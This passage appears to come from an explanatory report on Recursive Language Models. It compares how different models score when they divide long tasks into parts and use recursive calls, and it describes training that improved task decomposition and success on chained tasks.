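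With the weaker Qwen3-30B, the order was reversed. Direct reading averaged 22.6, Pi 19.0, the Python session 16.1 and the RLM 15.3. An RLM helps only if the model can program well and make recursive calls at the right times. Zhang and colleagues had already found this with Qwen3-8B in the original study, where training it on 1,000 successful runs of a larger model made it a much better RLM.

Even Qwen3.8-27B made calls to other models in only 43% of its RLM runs, and a third of the runs reached the limit of 40 rounds. The last row of the table shows the same model after Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab trained it to divide its work better. They had Claude Opus 5.5 study sample tasks and earlier runs, then write practice tasks with different content that could be solved with the same strategy. In some of these, prepared answers replaced real calls, which made practice cheaper. After training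 on about 8,000 example runs, the model made calls in 97% of its runs and needed 6.5 rounds on average, down from 18.4.

The 12.4-point gain is good evidence that dividing a task is a skill a model can learn separately from reading the parts. But Claude designed the practice for the eight kinds of task in the test, so the gain may be smaller on other kinds. When the researchers used reinforcement learning on the general short tasks instead, the average rose by only 2.4 points.

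Deeper recursion also needed training. In a final experiment, the model had to solve four tasks in a row, and each correct answer unlocked the next task. The trained RLM usually worked through all four in one growing history and completed 55.2% of the chains. Telling it to solve one task and then pass the rest to a new RLM with an empty history lowered its success rate to 47.2%. After training on examples of this strategy, it completed 77.5%.
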